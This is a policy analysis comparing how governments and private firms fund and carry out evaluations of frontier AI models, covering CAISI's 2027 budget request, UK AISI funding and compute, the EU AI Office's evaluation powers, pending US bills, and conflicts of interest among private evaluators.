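In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration asked for $16 million on top of CAISI's existing $11 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) gave the proposed total as $28 million instead of $27 million, probably because it included an adjustment for inflation.

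The increase would create 34 posts, including five evaluation scientists and two offensive cyber specialists. Most of the posts would pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. NIST expects to publish eight reports on leading models in 2027 with the extra money, and four without it. If five companies each released four major models a year, eight reports would cover 40% of those models. CAISI also runs tests that it does not publish, so the reports don't show all of its work.

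The same budget would cut NIST's total funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Its biotechnology programme, which develops reference materials and measurements for biology, would lose 35% of its funds. Tests of DNA and protein models need this expertise. Gates and Szakal report that the House's version gave NIST's laboratories $725 million in total, close to the $729 million requested, but Congress had not settled the final figure as of June.

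UK AISI has far more money than CAISI. DSIT (2025), the British department responsible for it, planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. At $1.30 to the pound, £60 million is $78 million, about seven times CAISI's current budget and nearly three times the amount requested. DSIT describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations". Inflation of 2% a year would reduce the real value of the fixed annual sum to under £57 million by 2029/30, while the cost of testing the most capable models could keep rising. An undated opinion article in the European Business Review puts the institute's staff at more than 150.

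The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave these figures to the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Many of the other staff do work that has little to do with testing, since the Commission also lists units in the office for robotics, health and innovation policy.

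### Public computers and who can use them

In a policy paper, the UK government commits to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for UK AISI. It plans to direct the country's remaining public computing towards research with the highest impact and towards national goals. A university team that tests models would have to compete for computing on those terms.

Private testing firms may be able to get computing power through the AI Research Resource, Britain's pool of public AI computers, which the government is expanding twentyfold, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Startups that the government's Sovereign AI Fund supports can apply to use it. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million hours of chip time. That would keep about 7,600 chips busy for a year.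 The applicants are building new models, cybersecurity tools and drug discovery platforms, among other things, so a testing firm would compete with companies that have products to sell.

CAISI's budget request has no separate line for computing. The requested increase includes about $1.8 million for equipment, roughly what 18 attempts like Anthropic's on HAWK would cost.

Public computers are useful only if the evaluator has the model's weights, as with open-weight language models and the many biological models that universities publish. Reserving 16 H200 chips for evaluators all year, enough to run a model with a trillion weights, would take about 140,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of what the British startups asked for. But if a government offered only supercomputer time, evaluators of closed models would depend on developers' credit as much as they do now.

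### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a provider, the company that puts a model on the market. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the provider's answers aren't enough to judge whether it is obeying the law, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk.

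For an evaluation, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 then allows it to require safety measures, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's plans to delay its rules on high-risk uses of AI do not directly affect Articles 91 to 93, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

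The Commission's right to demand access is much stronger than a voluntary agreement, but it may come too late to influence a release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the right is clearest afterwards. An order to withdraw a model would still work if the model was hosted, but not if its weights were already public.

The Commission also has few staff to use the power. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 staff in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027, which would bring the total to 111. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

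Forkast reported that on 29 August the AI Office sent formal requests for information on safety and copyright to more than 30 providers, and had issued no fines by early September. The two units have 71 people, little more than two per provider, and they have to read the replies before they can test anything. The right to appoint outside experts would help, provided the Commission can find experts who don't also work for the companies.

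### Proposals for who should do the testing

Several American proposals would assign the duty of testing new models, but they differ on whether it should go to a government agency, a government-funded research centre or a private firm.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Department of Defense name some federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors, with government agencies keeping the final decision. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, work for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. The proposal addresses a weakness in Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors.

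The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, which would keep the extra cost down. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They are less independent of the government. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, so a centre that found fault with the NSA's benchmark would be criticising its own sponsor. Like the order, Liu's plan covers only cyber abilities, so it would have to be extended to support tests of biological or video models.

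Three bills in Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Bill | Who would test | Main power over developers | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House |
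| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models need approval before release | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards | Revised House bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

None of these is law. The SAFE AI Act is still changing, and its sponsors were asking experts for comments when they released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined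 the new version. Other AI bills have also moved slowly. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

The SAFE AI Act would improve access the most, because evaluators inside a company could test a model before the company's staff began to use it. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this far too slow, given how quickly models improve. Some delay is hard to avoid, since the government would have to hire the evaluators. Placing ten at each of five companies would require 50 people, more than all the new posts NIST has requested for CAISI.

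A testing requirement also achieves little without enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that, under an earlier plan for CAISI to check models before release, releases would wait for months or the check would become a formality if CAISI couldn't keep up. The paper also suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

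Supporters of private verifiers reply that government rules can't keep pace with the technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backed the original FRONTIER Act, argued for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Competition might well produce better methods and lower prices, but if developers choose the verifier, verifiers may also compete by being easy to satisfy.

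Another bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would place a mandatory testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A draft bill described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) would write CAISI into law, under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. This would make the centre harder to abolish, but no more independent of the administration.

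Private auditing is moving ahead without any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on advanced AI has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### What public money could supply

Public money would probably do the most good in building better measures. Any developer can benefit from a good test without paying for it, so each has a reason to let someone else pay. A government could commission hidden questions and replace them regularly, pay experts to label video clips, and fund laboratory work on harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology. A state can afford some of this work more easily than a small evaluator can. For example, having people attempt 50 very long agent tasks could cost more than $1 million, about 4% of the budget that CAISI would have in 2027.

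However well funded, a public body would still have to judge how much danger is acceptable. It could consult more people than OpenAI did for its SHP2 threshold, and publish its reasons.

Money helps less with access than with the other requirements, as UK AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 showed. A government can make it easier for a developer to agree to testing by paying for secure rooms and vetted staff, or by acting as a neutral party that holds both sides' secrets. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers. If a developer still refuses, only a legal duty would secure access.

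Computing is easier to buy. A public fund could give evaluators a fixed sum for each major release to spend on calls to a hosted model or on rented chips. The fund would need a reserve for the most expensive models. More money would not help, however, if a developer limits how fast outsiders can send requests, or if a test takes five days and the testing window is only two.

Software may be the best value for public money. UK AISI paid for Inspect, and evaluators worldwide now use it for free. Five engineers on the higher of the two NIST salaries would cost about $850,000 a year before benefits. They could write and maintain the missing adapters for generated speech, video, DNA models and robot simulators, though developing better graders would still require separate research.

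### Public and private evaluators compared

Government bodies are slow to hire. NIST's budget assumes that its 34 new posts will provide the work of only 25 full-time staff in the first year, because many will be vacant for part of it. When the EU AI Office had about 125 staff, it still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Private firms can recruit faster and pay more, but a firm that hires someone from CAISI doesn't add to the supply of qualified evaluators, and a country needs far more of them than either sector has now.

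Political direction is a more serious problem. NIST's request lists American "dominance over foreign competitors" among the purposes of CAISI's expansion, and the $5 million for published evaluations is meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". An evaluator with those aims has a reason to be harder on Chinese models than on American ones. This doesn't prove CAISI's results are biased, but readers would need its methods and data to check. The dispute over British access also suggests a government may use testing to serve its wider interests.

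Public testing may also be too narrow. The executive order focuses on cyber abilities, and the Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift from making AI safe to protecting it from outside threats. CAISI's request is somewhat broader because it includes chemical and biological threats. Private evaluators don't fill the gap, since they also publish tests mostly of language models. Nobody has much commercial reason to test a university's DNA model, so that work will probably need public money.

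Private evaluators have a conflict of interest that public ones largely avoid. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. That condition would prevent the most blatant abuse, but a developer could still choose a less strict firm next time, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. The draft would also require evaluators to report an imminent severe risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, making it harder for a developer to hide the worst findings.

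In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff says he wants "truly independent" monitors to work within AI companies. Their independence depends on separating payment from the choice of evaluator. Developers could pay a fee into a public fund, and a public body could assign each test to an approved private firm, university or federally funded centre. Raising the $27 million requested for CAISI this way would cost five companies $5.4 million each.

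A government could abuse the power to assign evaluators by favouring those that share its aims. Drawing the evaluator by lot from an approved list would limit this abuse and stop developers from picking a friendly one. But for most kinds of model, the list would be very short at present. A public fund would have to spend its first years paying for training and for trial evaluations of models already on the market, so that enough organisations were qualified.
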